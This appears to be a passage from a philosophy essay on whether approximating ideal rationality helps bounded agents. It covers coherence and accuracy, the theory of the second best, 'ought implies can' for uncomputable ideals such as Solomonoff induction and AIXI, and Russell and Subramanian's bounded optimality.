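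This restores a version of Staffel's result. Some move towards coherence is certain to improve both accuracy and guidance if the scores used to measure them are similar enough. Konek proves this for one claim and its negation, but doesn't attempt a full defence of the similarity condition. The condition can fail. Two popular scores, the logarithmic and the spherical, are too different when a person's credences in the claim and its negation are 0.9 and 0.2. Any move towards coherence that is certain to improve one of these scores might then worsen the other. The practical benefit of becoming more coherent therefore depends on which decisions a person will face.

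### Whether luck can change the ranking

Babic (2021) argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that rankings of incoherent people by rationality are too sensitive to chance. If one person is more rational than another, and both see the same coin toss and respond to it in the same way, Babic thinks their ranking shouldn't depend on how the coin landed.

Let θ be a coin's chance of landing tails, somewhere between 0 and 1. A person's credences about θ form a curve, and for coherent credences the area under the curve is 1. Agent A's curve is 1/(1 − θ), which rises without limit near θ = 1. Agent B's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which rises at both ends. To update, both multiply their curves by θ if the coin lands tails and by 1 − θ if it lands heads. The areas are:

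| | Before the toss | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Infinite | 1 | Infinite |
| Agent B | 3.14 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

Before the toss, B is closer to coherence. Tails leaves the ranking unchanged, but heads makes A perfectly coherent and puts B behind.

The updating rule in this example omits a step of Bayes' rule, which normally divides the new curve by its area so that the result has area 1. Babic leaves this step out because it would erase the incoherence that we want to compare. But without it, even a coherent person becomes incoherent. If someone starts with a flat curve of height 1, their curve has an area of only 1/2 after one toss. The example may therefore reveal a fault in the rule rather than in the idea of degrees of coherence.

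Babic anticipates this objection. If we include the division, every curve with a finite area becomes coherent after one toss, so the degree of incoherence again makes no difference beyond whether the area is finite. Babic concludes that degrees of incoherence may be a poor guide within ordinary Bayesian reasoning, and that people who rely on them probably need a different rule for learning from evidence, though nobody has yet settled what that rule should be.

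We could also deny that the ranking has to stay the same. Agent A's fault is the infinite weight near θ = 1, where the coin almost never lands heads, so seeing heads happens to remove that fault. An agent's beliefs can improve by luck in this way. On this view, each ranking is correct when we make it, but an agent's present coherence is weak evidence of how coherent it will be after learning more.

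### When coherence costs accuracy

For an agent with limited time, aiming at coherence can mean giving up accuracy. Thorstad (2021), in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, illustrates this with someone choosing between three cars:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A buyer with a very simple rule compares prices and looks at safety only if the prices are equal. This buyer's preferences are consistent, but they include taking a much less safe car to save $400. A more sensible buyer ignores price differences below $1,000 and decides those cases on safety. This buyer prefers car A to B and B to C, because in each pair the first car is safer and the price difference is below $1,000. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the buyer also prefers C to A, and the preferences are circular.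 The more sensible rule usually leads to better choices by bringing in more information only when that seems worthwhile, which is also why the resulting preferences are not always consistent.

Using several methods has a similar effect. Thorstad describes a shopper who carefully compares two cereals, buys the better one by habit for months, and then compares them again. If the usual cereal has been getting smaller and more expensive, the shopper may switch even though neither cereal has changed since the previous week. The switch is inconsistent with the previous week's choice, but a shopper who always bought by habit would keep buying the worse cereal. Thorstad also notes that people are often less coherent than simpler animals, and that nobody has credibly documented incoherence in plants.

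These examples seem to conflict with De Bona and Staffel's theorem that the right move towards coherence always improves accuracy. Thorstad answers that the theorem compares sets of credences, while the tradeoff is between procedures for producing them. Suppose one forecaster reports 0.5 for every claim and 0.5 for its negation. He is perfectly coherent without any effort, and his Brier score is always 0.50 (lower is better). Another looks for evidence about each claim and its negation separately, and often arrives at 0.9 and 0.3. If nine in ten of the claims she rates this way are true, her average score is 0.22. She could still improve, as the theorem implies, because 0.8 and 0.2 would lower the average to 0.20. Making that correction for one claim takes a moment. Making it for thousands of related claims might use up the time she needs for collecting evidence, which would make her less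 accurate.

Thorstad says only that the tradeoff occurs often, but not always. Even so, it is a problem for anyone who thinks limited agents should be as coherent as they can. They could say that coherence belongs to a special kind of rationality that doesn't determine what people ought to do, but this concedes most of the practical question. If they insist that people ought to be coherent anyway, they have to explain why people should accept less accurate beliefs and worse decisions for the sake of coherence. It is more plausible that coherence is one consideration to weigh against others, but nobody has a convincing account of how much weight it should get.

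### Whether an imperfect agent has an ideal counterpart

Measuring how far someone is from an ideal requires knowing what the ideal would be in that person's situation. Daoust argues in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals* that the question of what the ideal would be sometimes has no answer.

Suppose a fair coin has landed but you haven't looked at it. Your ideal counterpart has a credence of 0.5 in heads. If you then see tails, your counterpart's credence in heads must drop too, because the comparison is fair only if you both have the same information. Now suppose you read about an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman named Linda. Most participants judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is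 a bank teller. You realise you made the same mistake, so you know you aren't an ideal reasoner. Your ideal counterpart can't know this about itself, because it is an ideal reasoner.

The missing knowledge matters because people can respond to it well or badly. A sensible person who learned of this weakness might trust her own calculations less and ask experts more often. This seems more rational than carrying on as before, but we can't measure how close it is to what an ideal reasoner with the same knowledge would do, because no such reasoner is possible.

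One reply is to keep only the standards that don't depend on a person's information. Coherence is one of these, so the objection doesn't affect De Bona and Staffel's theorem. But this reply excludes most other Bayesian standards, such as updating correctly on evidence. Another reply is to replace the ideal counterpart with an ideal adviser, who can know all about the person's faults. Daoust points out that this adviser would probably recommend quick rules of thumb suited to a human brain, and so wouldn't show why the Bayesian ideal matters. We also can't ignore knowledge of our own faults, since it clearly affects what we should believe.

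Daoust concludes that approximation can justify Bayesian ideals in many situations but not all, which leaves room for other defences of ideal norms, such as Jennifer Carr's.

Solomonoff induction partly avoids this problem. Its prior assigns a value to every string of data, including one containing a complete record of a particular person's errors, so it always gives a prediction to compare with that person's own. But given that record, it would predict the person's next errors without showing how to compensate for them.

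### The theory of the second best

Compensating for a fault can mean departing further from what an ideal agent would do. The best-known argument for this comes from economics. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster argued that making an economy more like a perfectly competitive market does not always make people better off.

They considered the problem of choosing several quantities x₁, …, xₙ to make some total F as high as possible, subject to a limit G on which combinations are available. At the best combination, the quantities satisfy a set of conditions of the form

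$$\frac{F_i}{F_n}=\frac{G_i}{G_n}$$

where Fᵢ is the rate at which F rises with quantity i, and Gᵢ is the corresponding rate for the limit. Suppose something makes it impossible to satisfy one of these conditions. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that the best combination still available will generally violate the other conditions as well. If one industry can't be efficient, for example, making all the others efficient may not maximise welfare.

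Meeting more of an ideal's conditions can make the result worse. Suppose three clerks pass a figure along, and each should pass on exactly what they receive. The first subtracts 10, the second adds 6 and the third adds 4, so the errors cancel and the final figure is right. If only the second and third clerks stop making mistakes, two of the three conditions are met, but the final figure is 10 too low.

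In *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, Daoust (2024) lists some signs that a problem is of this kind. The quantities may cancel each other out, as the clerks' errors do. They may work only in combination, like a car and petrol, or they may be substitutes, like two cars when you need only one. In each case, you can't choose the best value for one quantity without considering the others.

The theorem establishes that partial compliance with an ideal can be a mistake, but not that the mistake is usually serious. In one of Daoust's examples, the loss is small. The total is ab + bc + ca, and its highest possible value is about 1.218. An extra constraint blocks one of the two conditions for reaching that value. The highest total still available is about 1.108, and reaching it requires breaking the other condition too. Someone who kept the other condition by holding b and c equal would get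 about 1.097, only 1% less.

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) separates the theory's mathematics from its economic interpretation. Political philosophers had mostly relied on informal examples, such as Robert Goodin's. In his example, your ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, but the dealer doesn't have one. You might prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes, which has none of the ideal car's three features, to a new silver Ford, which has two. Critics answered that colour and age are superficial. If we described the cars by what makes them valuable, such as comfort and reliability, the Mercedes would probably be closer to the Rolls-Royce than the Ford. Many concluded that the theory warns against copying an ideal's institutions but doesn't affect the underlying principles.

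Wiens disagrees, arguing that the theorem applies whenever people have to trade off several criteria to reach an overall judgement, even criteria as fundamental as freedom and equality. If a society can't achieve the ideal balance between those two, the ideal balance between freedom and security may no longer be the right one to aim for. But Wiens also thinks that people overuse the theorem, because its warning applies only to some obstacles, and others call for exactly the adjustment we would expect. In *Assessing ideal theories*, Wiens (2016) likewise argues that the theorem doesn't refute the general view that reforms should aim at an ideal.

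### Second-best beliefs

Someone who can't meet one standard of rationality can sometimes do better by violating another. Suppose a man knows that a claim has a 50% chance of being true, but a bias he can't correct keeps his credence in it at 0.6. Coherence requires a credence of 0.4 in its negation, which gives him an expected Brier score of 0.52. A credence of 0.5 in the negation would make him incoherent as well as biased, but it would improve his expected score to 0.51.

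Yet this example supports approximation in another sense. The ideal credences are 0.5 and 0.5. The squared distance from them is 0.01 for the pair 0.6 and 0.5, and 0.02 for the pair 0.6 and 0.4. The better pair is closer to the ideal credences, although it satisfies fewer of the ideal's requirements. So the example refutes the advice to satisfy as many requirements as possible, but not the advice to stay close to the ideal credences.

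The same is true of Daoust's more elaborate example of second-best credences, which looks for the credences that minimize a person's total distance from two Bayesian standards. When a constraint blocks one of the conditions for reaching zero distance, the best remaining credences break the other condition. But they are the best because their distance is the smallest the constraint allows. Daoust also describes this application of the theorem as indirect, since Bayesian standards are usually all-or-nothing and the theorem needs continuous quantities.

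Joshua DiPaolo applies the idea to belief less formally. He argues that fallible people need secondary norms to compensate for their imperfections. The woman who defers to experts because she is bad at probability follows such a norm. Deferring makes her more rational but in this respect less like the ideal, since a perfect calculator would have no reason to defer to anyone. Daoust objects that DiPaolo's ideals are not defined as the highest point of some function, so Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. That weakens the appeal to economics, but the example is convincing without it.

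### What structure an ideal needs

Much of this disagreement comes from the ambiguity of "closer". Daoust distinguishes getting closer to the ideal's quantities, to its value, to its individual features, and to the relationships between its parts, and these can conflict. If value first falls and then rises on the way to the ideal, someone who can go only a short distance does better to stay put or go the other way. And if an ideal party has 100 guests and cake for 100, a host with no guests still shouldn't bake for 100. Keeping the relationship of one piece per guest gives better advice here. The theory of the second best threatens this more plausible kind of approximation.

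The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests a condition under which approximation works. If the value of each state can be divided into the contributions of features that are valuable in themselves, and having more of any of them is always better, then the best state we can reach is plausibly also the closest to the ideal in those features. However, the measure of closeness has to reflect how much each feature matters, because falling three units short on a trivial good may be better than falling one unit short on an important one. If we measure closeness by lost value, the claim is true but hardly informative, since finding out how much value each option loses was the original problem.

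Coherence has a more useful structure. The distance between a set of credences and coherence can be calculated without knowing which claims are true, and reducing that distance along the right path is certain to improve accuracy. This is because the set of coherent credences is convex, meaning it has no dents, and its corners are the possible combinations of truth and falsehood. The right path is difficult to find because there can be so many combinations to consider, more than a billion for 30 unrelated claims. The theorems above also assume a finite set of sentences in a simple logic. In a richer logic, no program can determine for every sentence whether it is a logical truth, so no program can always find the nearest coherent credences.

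Prediction has a similar structure if "closer" means covering more of the possible sources of data. Suppose we add a source to a computable mixture, giving it 1% of the weight and leaving 99% for the old mixture. By the regret bound, the new mixture's total log loss can exceed the old mixture's by at most about 0.015 bits and the new source's by at most about 6.6 bits, however long the data are. If the new source predicts the data perfectly and the old mixture does no better than guessing, the new mixture's advantage over the old one grows by almost one bit with every symbol. Each step towards universality can therefore reduce the loss without limit while increasing it by a tiny amount at most, though it also takes more computing time.

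Running an approximation of Solomonoff's prior for longer doesn't have this structure, because the prediction is a ratio of two estimates. Their errors can cancel, as the clerks' errors did, so correcting one estimate before the other can make the prediction worse.

A definition of value that adds up separate benefits has the structure Schwarz describes, as long as the agent can assess each benefit on its own. A definition such as Ku's doesn't, because it interprets a brain, extrapolates from its standards and then combines everyone's results, and each step depends on the one before. An interpretation of the woman who usually catches the 8:15 train can reverse both her goal and her way of pursuing goals and still predict her behaviour perfectly. Correcting only the goal produces a description of a woman who wants to catch the train and takes care to miss it. This is an improvement for someone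 who only wants to know her goal. But Ku's program also simulates what people would go on to think and do, and for that purpose correcting one error is worse than correcting neither.

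## Whether "ought implies can" rules out uncomputable ideals

Some philosophers would reject an uncomputable ideal without asking whether it helps to get closer to it. Nobody can be required to lift a five-ton boulder by hand, and Thorstad argues in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* that nobody can be required to carry out reasoning they can't execute either. The general principle is that "ought" implies "can", and it leads to a short argument:

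1. An agent ought to follow a rule only if it can follow it.
2. No agent can follow an uncomputable rule.
3. So no agent ought to follow an uncomputable rule.

The second premise assumes that agents can't reliably do what no program can do. This is reasonable, since nobody knows of a physical process that solves the halting problem, and someone who guesses the answers to n halting questions by tossing a coin has one chance in 2ⁿ of getting them all right. But "follow" and "can" both have several meanings, and it is hard to find a pair of meanings that makes both premises true.

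### Single acts and whole policies

A rule can be uncomputable even if every act it requires is easy. For example, anyone can press either button under the rule "press the left button if the given program halts, and the right button if it doesn't".

The same is true of AIXI if its lifetime is fixed. Leike and Hutter point out that only finitely many policies differ over the first m turns, so the best one is a finite table that some program prints. With two possible percepts per turn, a ten-turn policy has to specify an action for each of 1,023 sequences of earlier percepts. If there are also two actions, there are 2¹⁰²³ such tables, and an agent that happened to contain the right one would follow AIXI's policy. Because every fixed lifetime has a computable best policy, Leike and Hutter consider the function that takes *any* lifetime and returns the best policy for it. No program computes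 that function, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

For every lifetime, some program prints the best policy, but no single program does so for all lifetimes. The second premise is false if "follow" means doing what the rule requires on each occasion in a finite life, and true if it means having a general method that gives the rule's answer in every case.

Some moral theories are explicitly about single acts. *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?* defines a right act as one whose outcome is no worse than that of any alternative the agent could perform. Such a rule can't require an impossible act, but it can still fail to permit any act, as in the earlier case of the button, where waiting one more turn to press it is always better. That problem has nothing to do with computability, since the rewards are easy to calculate.

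### The safe and the chess champion

Being able to perform the right act without knowing which act it is may seem too weak a sense of "can". *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (Howard-Snyder 1997) makes this objection to the theory that people ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. A novice can make each move in many series of chess moves, at least one of which would beat the world champion Anatoly Karpov, yet the novice can't beat Karpov. Howard-Snyder argues that for the same reason people can't produce the best consequences available to them, so the theory requires the impossible. On this account of ability, a person can do something only if trying to do it would significantly raise the chance of doing it.

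Erik Carlson disagreed in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism* (1999). Andrić (2016) discusses Carlson's example of a safe that opens to the combination 448-961-5237. Someone who doesn't know the combination can still dial any ten digits, including these. Carlson suggests that this person *can* open the safe, because they would succeed in dialing these digits if they tried, and doing so would open it.

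Andrić rejects this suggestion because it gives people too many abilities. By the same reasoning, anyone who can type could write an article explaining how to cure AIDS. If people could do this in the sense that matters morally, they would be obliged to do it, but nobody thinks they are.

Carlson also replied that even if nobody can "produce the best consequences", the theory doesn't impose that duty. Andrić develops this into a better defence. The theory states what makes an act right, and the resulting duty is to dial 448-961-5237 or to play a particular series of moves. The person can do that but doesn't know it is their duty, which is a different problem from being unable to do it. Howard-Snyder had objected that such a theory would be a huge list of unrelated duties. Andrić answers that the duties are related because the same formula explains each of them.

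Carlson's safe is easier to open than an uncomputable rule is to apply. At one combination per second, a person could try all ten billion in about 317 years, and the door would open when they reached the correct one. If the rule is to press the right button when a program never halts, there may never be a comparable event to show that the program won't halt. Still, an agent can often comply by Howard-Snyder's test, because trying to work out whether a small program halts raises the chance of a correct answer well above one half. For five-state busy beaver machines, the answers are now known. The agent lacks the ability to comply only over the whole infinite list of cases.

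An adviser who knew every answer would change what a bounded agent can do, but might not recommend what an ideal agent would do. In *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999), Howard-Snyder notes that even people who obeyed God's commands wouldn't necessarily produce the best consequences. God would presumably allow for human error and disobedience when choosing what to command.

Andrew Cortens objects that if ignorance can remove a duty, people who can't discover the correct moral theory might have no duties at all. Howard-Snyder replies that moral questions are usually not so hard, and that earnestly trying to do right almost always makes success more likely. This is plausible for everyday morality. But every method fails in some cases when the standard is uncomputable, so there the reply's plausibility depends on how likely an agent is to meet those cases.

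### What "ought" holds fixed

What a person ought to do also depends on what we hold fixed about their situation. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (Carr 2022) relies on an account from linguistics in which "ought" depends on a ranking of possibilities from better to worse and a set of circumstances the speaker holds fixed. "You ought to do X" is true if you do X in all the highest-ranked possibilities compatible with those circumstances.

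Suppose Kerry's library books are due at 6:00. She ought to return them by then. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, and both use the library's ranking of possibilities, but the second leaves out those in which the books arrive on time.

Carr thinks ideal and non-ideal norms of belief are related in the same way. You ought never to lose evidence, but if you have forgotten some, your credences ought to fit the evidence you remember. The first norm holds none of your cognitive limits fixed, and the second holds one fixed. What someone "can" do also depends on what we hold fixed. Carr can grasp her ankles from a standing backbend if we allow for a few years of stretching, but not if we hold fixed how tight her muscles are today.

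On this account "ought" always implies "can" in some sense, but the ideal "ought" may imply little more than metaphysical possibility, meaning that there is some way things could have been in which the agent complied. Solomonoff induction passes this test. A machine that took one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter of a second over its third, and so on would finish infinitely many steps in two seconds, and could then report whether any given program halts. The description of such a machine isn't contradictory, even though nobody expects to build one.

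Other ideals do fail the test. No possible predictor converges to the truth on every sequence, including uncomputable ones, because Putnam's construction defeats uncomputable predictors too. For a similar reason, Carr rejects the norm of believing every truth. Suppose it will rain and you are uncertain whether it will. If you came to believe both truths, the second would become false.

Even if an ideal is possible, people may have no use for it. The economist Amartya Sen observed that a hiker can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which is the highest in the world. Carr replies that only the top of the ranking does not depend on convention.

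Her argument starts from the claim that we call beliefs rational to help people trust what others tell them. This requires people, whose abilities are limited, to agree on a small stock of rules for reasoning. Suppose someone jumps directly from the axioms of arithmetic to Lagrange's theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The jump follows a rule that never leads from truth to falsehood, but others would dismiss the jump as a lucky guess, because no community could learn to approve every such leap separately. A different small stock of rules might have worked equally well, so the choice is partly a convention. An ideal reasoner can use every valid rule, so nobody has to choose a stock for it.

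However, Solomonoff induction is a poor example of an ideal without conventions, because even an unlimited reasoner would have to choose a universal machine. Carr similarly allows that the choice of a single correct prior may itself be conventional if several rules for learning from evidence have an equal claim to lead to the truth. In that case, a reasoner without cognitive limits would not need to choose among valid rules of deduction but would still need to choose a prior.

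The top of the ranking also doesn't determine what comes below it. Similarly, a library's rule that books must be returned on time doesn't determine the fines for late ones. Carr accepts this and thinks the norms for limited people depend on psychology and social convention as well as on the ideal.

Daoust (2026), in *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals*, makes two objections to Carr. The first is that anyone who wants robust norms must confirm that the central results about ideal reasoners also hold in other contexts. The second is that understanding the fundamental nature of epistemic norms requires the frameworks of non-ideal epistemology. The results about Solomonoff induction illustrate the first objection. The regret bound carries over to mixtures that people can run, but the guarantee that different priors will come to agree may not, and someone who studied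 only the ideal could not tell which result to rely on.

### Which limits excuse an agent

Carr also argues that our choice of which limits to hold fixed is arbitrary. We excuse people for their limited memory and processing speed but not for overestimating how well they drive, though both failings are widespread and people can partly overcome both. We also rarely make allowances for one person being worse at reasoning than another, although we do adjust practical obligations to what each person can do. For example, Jeff Bezos may be obliged to give away $123 billion, but someone who doesn't have the money isn't.

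Thorstad proposes to hold fixed an agent's cognitive architecture, meaning the features that stay constant over time and across tasks. The architecture includes the capacity of working memory but not the beliefs currently in it. This sorts Carr's examples fairly well. Slow processing is an excuse, but using an unreliable rule of thumb isn't, because the same brain could have used a better one. The proposal also allows for differences between individuals, and between people and machines. Thorstad admits that the boundary isn't perfectly sharp, but points out that the boundary between culpable and non-culpable ignorance isn't either.

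No known architecture includes an oracle for halting questions, so on this view nobody is required to have a general method for an uncomputable rule. But the standard that Thorstad's approach applies to the remaining options can itself be uncomputable. He gives the example of a standard that requires agents to use the most reliable inference rule available to them. Suppose an alarm will sound if a certain program halts, and an agent has only two rules, one predicting that the alarm will eventually sound and the other that it never will. The agent can use either rule, but no general method picks the more reliable one for every such program.

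Someone who holds Thorstad's view could accept that agents, like the person with the safe, are sometimes required to do what they have no general way of identifying. Or they could require only that agents search sensibly for a good rule, but they would then need a standard for judging searches.

### Standards that nobody can apply

Moral philosophers often separate the question of what makes an act right from the question of how to decide what to do. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction to defend the theory that an act is right if no alternative would do more good. Critics had objected that the theory is impossible to use, because a drowning man would die while his rescuer calculated the benefits of saving him. The theory also seemed to lead to an infinite regress. If an agent is choosing between A and B, calculating which is better is a third option, calculating whether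 to calculate is a fourth, and so on.

Bales thinks that such arguments confuse an account of rightness with a procedure for making decisions. A rescuer who jumps in at once may do what the theory counts as right without consulting it. Someone who defends an uncomputable standard can give the same answer. But Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, warns that it can be problematic to tell people to decide by rules while denying that rules have any part in what makes acts right.

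The critics of utilitarianism mostly complained about a shortage of time and information. With an uncomputable standard, unlimited time may not be enough even to compare two options. Leike and Hutter give general results on how hard it is to tell which of two values is larger, and it depends on how far from computable the values are:

| Kind of value | If A is better than B, can a program eventually confirm it? |
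|---|---|
| Computable | Yes. Only exact ties stay unresolved |
| Lower semicomputable | Yes if B has a known value, but not in general |
| Limit computable | Not in general, though its guesses settle on the right answer |
| Not limit computable | Not in general, and its guesses may never settle |

For example, suppose A is better than B if a certain program halts, and B is better if it never does. We can confirm that A is better if we run the program and it halts, but if it keeps running, we may never be able to confirm that B is better.

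A standard can still be useful when direct comparison fails. A proof can sometimes show that one method is better than another without evaluating the standard in any particular case, as with the regret bound for mixtures. An agent can also have evidence about what the standard implies, as in Christiano's example of torture.

But suppose there were no such proofs, and nothing anyone could observe made one verdict more likely than another. The standard might still determine which acts were right, but it couldn't affect what a reasonable person did. The hashed version of Christiano's definition comes close to this for an AI system that can't reverse the hash. Whether a standard can guide an agent therefore depends on whether the agent can get evidence about its verdicts, which the standard's place in the arithmetical hierarchy doesn't determine.

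### Limit computability as a weakened "can"

Leike and Hutter require an ideal for a perfect agent to be limit computable. This is a weak form of "ought implies can", in which "can" means that some program's answers converge to the ideal's, given unlimited time and memory.

The condition is an odd compromise as a claim about what agents can do. It leaves out the limits on time and memory that every real agent has, but keeps the inability to answer halting questions. A program could print nonsense for its first 10¹⁰⁰ steps and still converge, so an agent that lives for 10²⁰ steps may get no more help from a limit computable ideal than from one that is far less computable.

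The condition also excludes some standards that people use successfully. Much software must halt on every input, yet there is no method whose guesses about whether a program does so converge on the right answer for every program. Programmers meet the requirement by writing programs that they can prove will halt, such as those whose loops count down from a fixed number. They don't need a test that works for all programs, because they choose which program to write.

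Universal reliability is different because no program has it. This suggests that it is better to ask whether some program can meet a proposed ideal, or provably come close, than whether the ideal is limit computable. The software requirement passes this test, although it fails Leike and Hutter's test of limit computability. Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable, but every rule for when to stop computing them gives up universal reliability. A program can therefore come close to them only in some weaker sense, which a defender of the ideal has to specify.

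Leike and Hutter's condition is therefore reasonable for someone who plans to run an approximation for longer and longer, but it is too strong to require of all ideals.

### A limit that every machine shares

Most discussions of "ought implies can" concern human limits, which can change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of checking a person's 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency by going through every combination of true and false. There are about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to go through them. A cleverer method can often check consistency without trying every combination, but no algorithm can solve the halting problem in general.

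In *Belief First*, Huber suggests that an ideal agent is one that can do whatever is physically possible, so that "ought implies can" places no further limit on what it should believe. He reasons that technology may one day allow people to do anything physically possible, but never what is physically impossible. However, he also says that ideal agents have no computational limits and believe all logical truths. These descriptions conflict if no physical process can compute more than a program can, because no program can tell for every sentence whether it is a logical truth.

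The difference can also affect blame. Howard-Snyder notes that an inability doesn't excuse people if it results from their own failures. A doctor who can't read a scan may be at fault for not having learned how. Nobody could be at fault for lacking a general solution to the halting problem, since no preparation could have provided one. In a particular case, though, the two kinds of inability may excuse equally. Someone who fails to work out within an hour whether a program halts is no more to blame if the answer would take a century to compute than if no known method would find it.

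Uncomputability might also answer Carr's complaint that the choice of which limits to hold fixed is arbitrary. The line between what programs can and can't compute is sharp, the same for every computer with enough memory, and independent of convention. We could therefore hold fixed only that an agent is computable and ask what it ought to do.

Predictors can be ranked by their total log loss on computable sequences. One ranks at least as high as another if its loss exceeds the other's by at most some fixed amount on every such sequence, and strictly higher if, in addition, the other's loss exceeds its own without limit on at least one. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor does badly on some computable sequence. Mixing it with a predictor that gets that sequence right produces a computable predictor that ranks strictly higher. So there is no best computable predictor, and if "ought"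 refers to the best possibilities, it has nothing to refer to in this case.

If we also limit the length of the program, there are finitely many candidates and at least one that no other beats. But someone would have to choose the limit, which brings back Carr's complaint. They would then have to find such a program, which is like opening the safe.

We could instead change the definition to cover cases with no best option. On this version, an agent ought to do X if, from any starting point, it can reach an option that involves X, and every option ranked at least as high as that one also involves X. A computable agent then ought to learn to predict *each* computable sequence, because it can always mix in a source for that sequence, and any predictor ranked at least as high will also learn to predict it. But no computable agent can learn to predict them all. Unlike ordinary conflicting duties,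 such as promises to be in two places at once, any finite number of these requirements can be met together, so "ought implies can" fails only for the whole infinite set.

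## Using an ideal to design rules for bounded agents

Someone could use an uncomputable ideal to work out what a limited agent should do, even if nobody has to follow the ideal itself. An agent that follows the resulting rule may behave nothing like the ideal.

### Taking advice from an ideal self

In the 1990s, the moral philosopher Michael Smith used a well-known example from Gary Watson to contrast two models of what a person has reason to do. A man has just lost badly at squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. If he were calm and perfectly rational, he would walk across the court and shake the winner's hand. But if he tries that while angry, he will probably hit his opponent once he is within reach. On the example model, people should do what their ideal selves would do, so the man should go and shake hands. On the advice model, which Smith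 defended, people should do what their ideal selves would want them to do in their actual condition, so he should leave at once.

Christiano's value definition uses an idealised self in a similar way, as a standard for judging an AI system's behaviour and not as a model to copy. But advice can help a person only if they can find out what it is. The squash player can guess his calm self's advice because he knows his own temper and can imagine being calm. An adviser who could answer every halting question might tell an agent to press the left button, but the agent would have no general method for working that out itself.

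Even when an ideal adviser is uncomputable, we can sometimes know what general policy it would recommend. For example, by the regret bound, adding a new source to a predictor's mixture with a small weight can do little harm and may greatly improve the predictions. An ideal adviser would therefore recommend adding the source if the extra computing time matters little, and we can know this without knowing what the adviser would predict.

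A further problem arises when the ideal has knowledge that the agent lacks. Hughes, in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, imagines a true theorem that is extremely hard to prove. An ideal mind proves it without effort and believes it. A person who can't prove it would only be guessing and should suspend judgement. It would be a mistake for that person to copy the ideal mind or to follow an adviser who just said "believe the theorem". The advice model has to limit the adviser to recommendations that the person could identify and act on.

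Hughes proposes a rule that doesn't involve an adviser. It is rational to believe something only if you can do so in a way that is reliably correct, and if you can't, you should suspend judgement because you can't. If the evidence makes the probability of rain in Paris exactly 0.67745, an ideal mind will believe that figure, but someone who can't calculate it should believe only that the probability is between, say, 0.5 and 0.8. Applying the rule still requires someone to choose which of a person's limits to treat as fixed, since with years of study a person might be able to prove a theorem they can't prove now.

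### The best program for a given machine

Computer scientists have a more exact way to hold an agent's limits fixed. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define the best design for an agent as

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\operatorname{argmax}_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

Here M is a machine, 𝓛_M is the set of programs that can run on it, and **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability. V is the expected utility of running program l on M in those environments. An agent that runs the program with the highest V is *bounded optimal*.

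A perfectly rational agent maximises the same quantity over every possible way of turning observations into actions, including ways that no program on the machine could carry out in time. Even a computable way may be too slow to use, because the world keeps changing while the program runs. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

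Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with three decision rules:

- The fast rule takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, meaning that its recommended action has an expected reward of 0.2.
- The medium rule takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5.
- The slow rule takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7.

A rule recommends nothing until it finishes. When the deadline arrives, the agent acts on the best recommendation it has, and gets nothing if it has none. The expected rewards are:

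| Program | Deadline at 4 seconds | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline at 8 seconds | Deadline equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast rule | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium rule | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow rule | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Fast rule, then medium rule | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With unlimited time, the slow rule is best. With 4 seconds, an agent that starts the slow rule and stops when time runs out gets nothing, while the fast rule gets 0.2. So the best program for the 4-second deadline is a different program rather than the slow rule cut short. The best program also depends on the machine. On a machine twice as fast, the slow rule takes 3.5 seconds and becomes the best choice for the same deadline.

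When the deadline is uncertain, a sequence of rules can do better than any single rule. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads postcodes and must sort each letter before the next one arrives. It could choose from 40 neural networks, and the slower ones were assumed to be more accurate, so an ideal reader with no time limit would have no use for the quick ones. At the best speed, around six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable, because the sequence had a quick answer ready if the next letter came early.

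### Finding the best program

The definition doesn't provide a way to find the program. Eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian note that at least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess, but nobody can say which. If the games and the machine's memory are finite, the search is computable but would take far too long to run. If the environments were those of Solomonoff's prior, even the programs' scores would be uncomputable.

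An agent that tried to solve this problem for itself before each decision would waste its time. So would an agent that tried to choose the best *computation* for each decision, since choosing computations also takes computation. Bounded optimality avoids this regress by scoring whole programs. Any time a program spends choosing computations counts against its score, and the program doesn't have to prove that its own design is the best.

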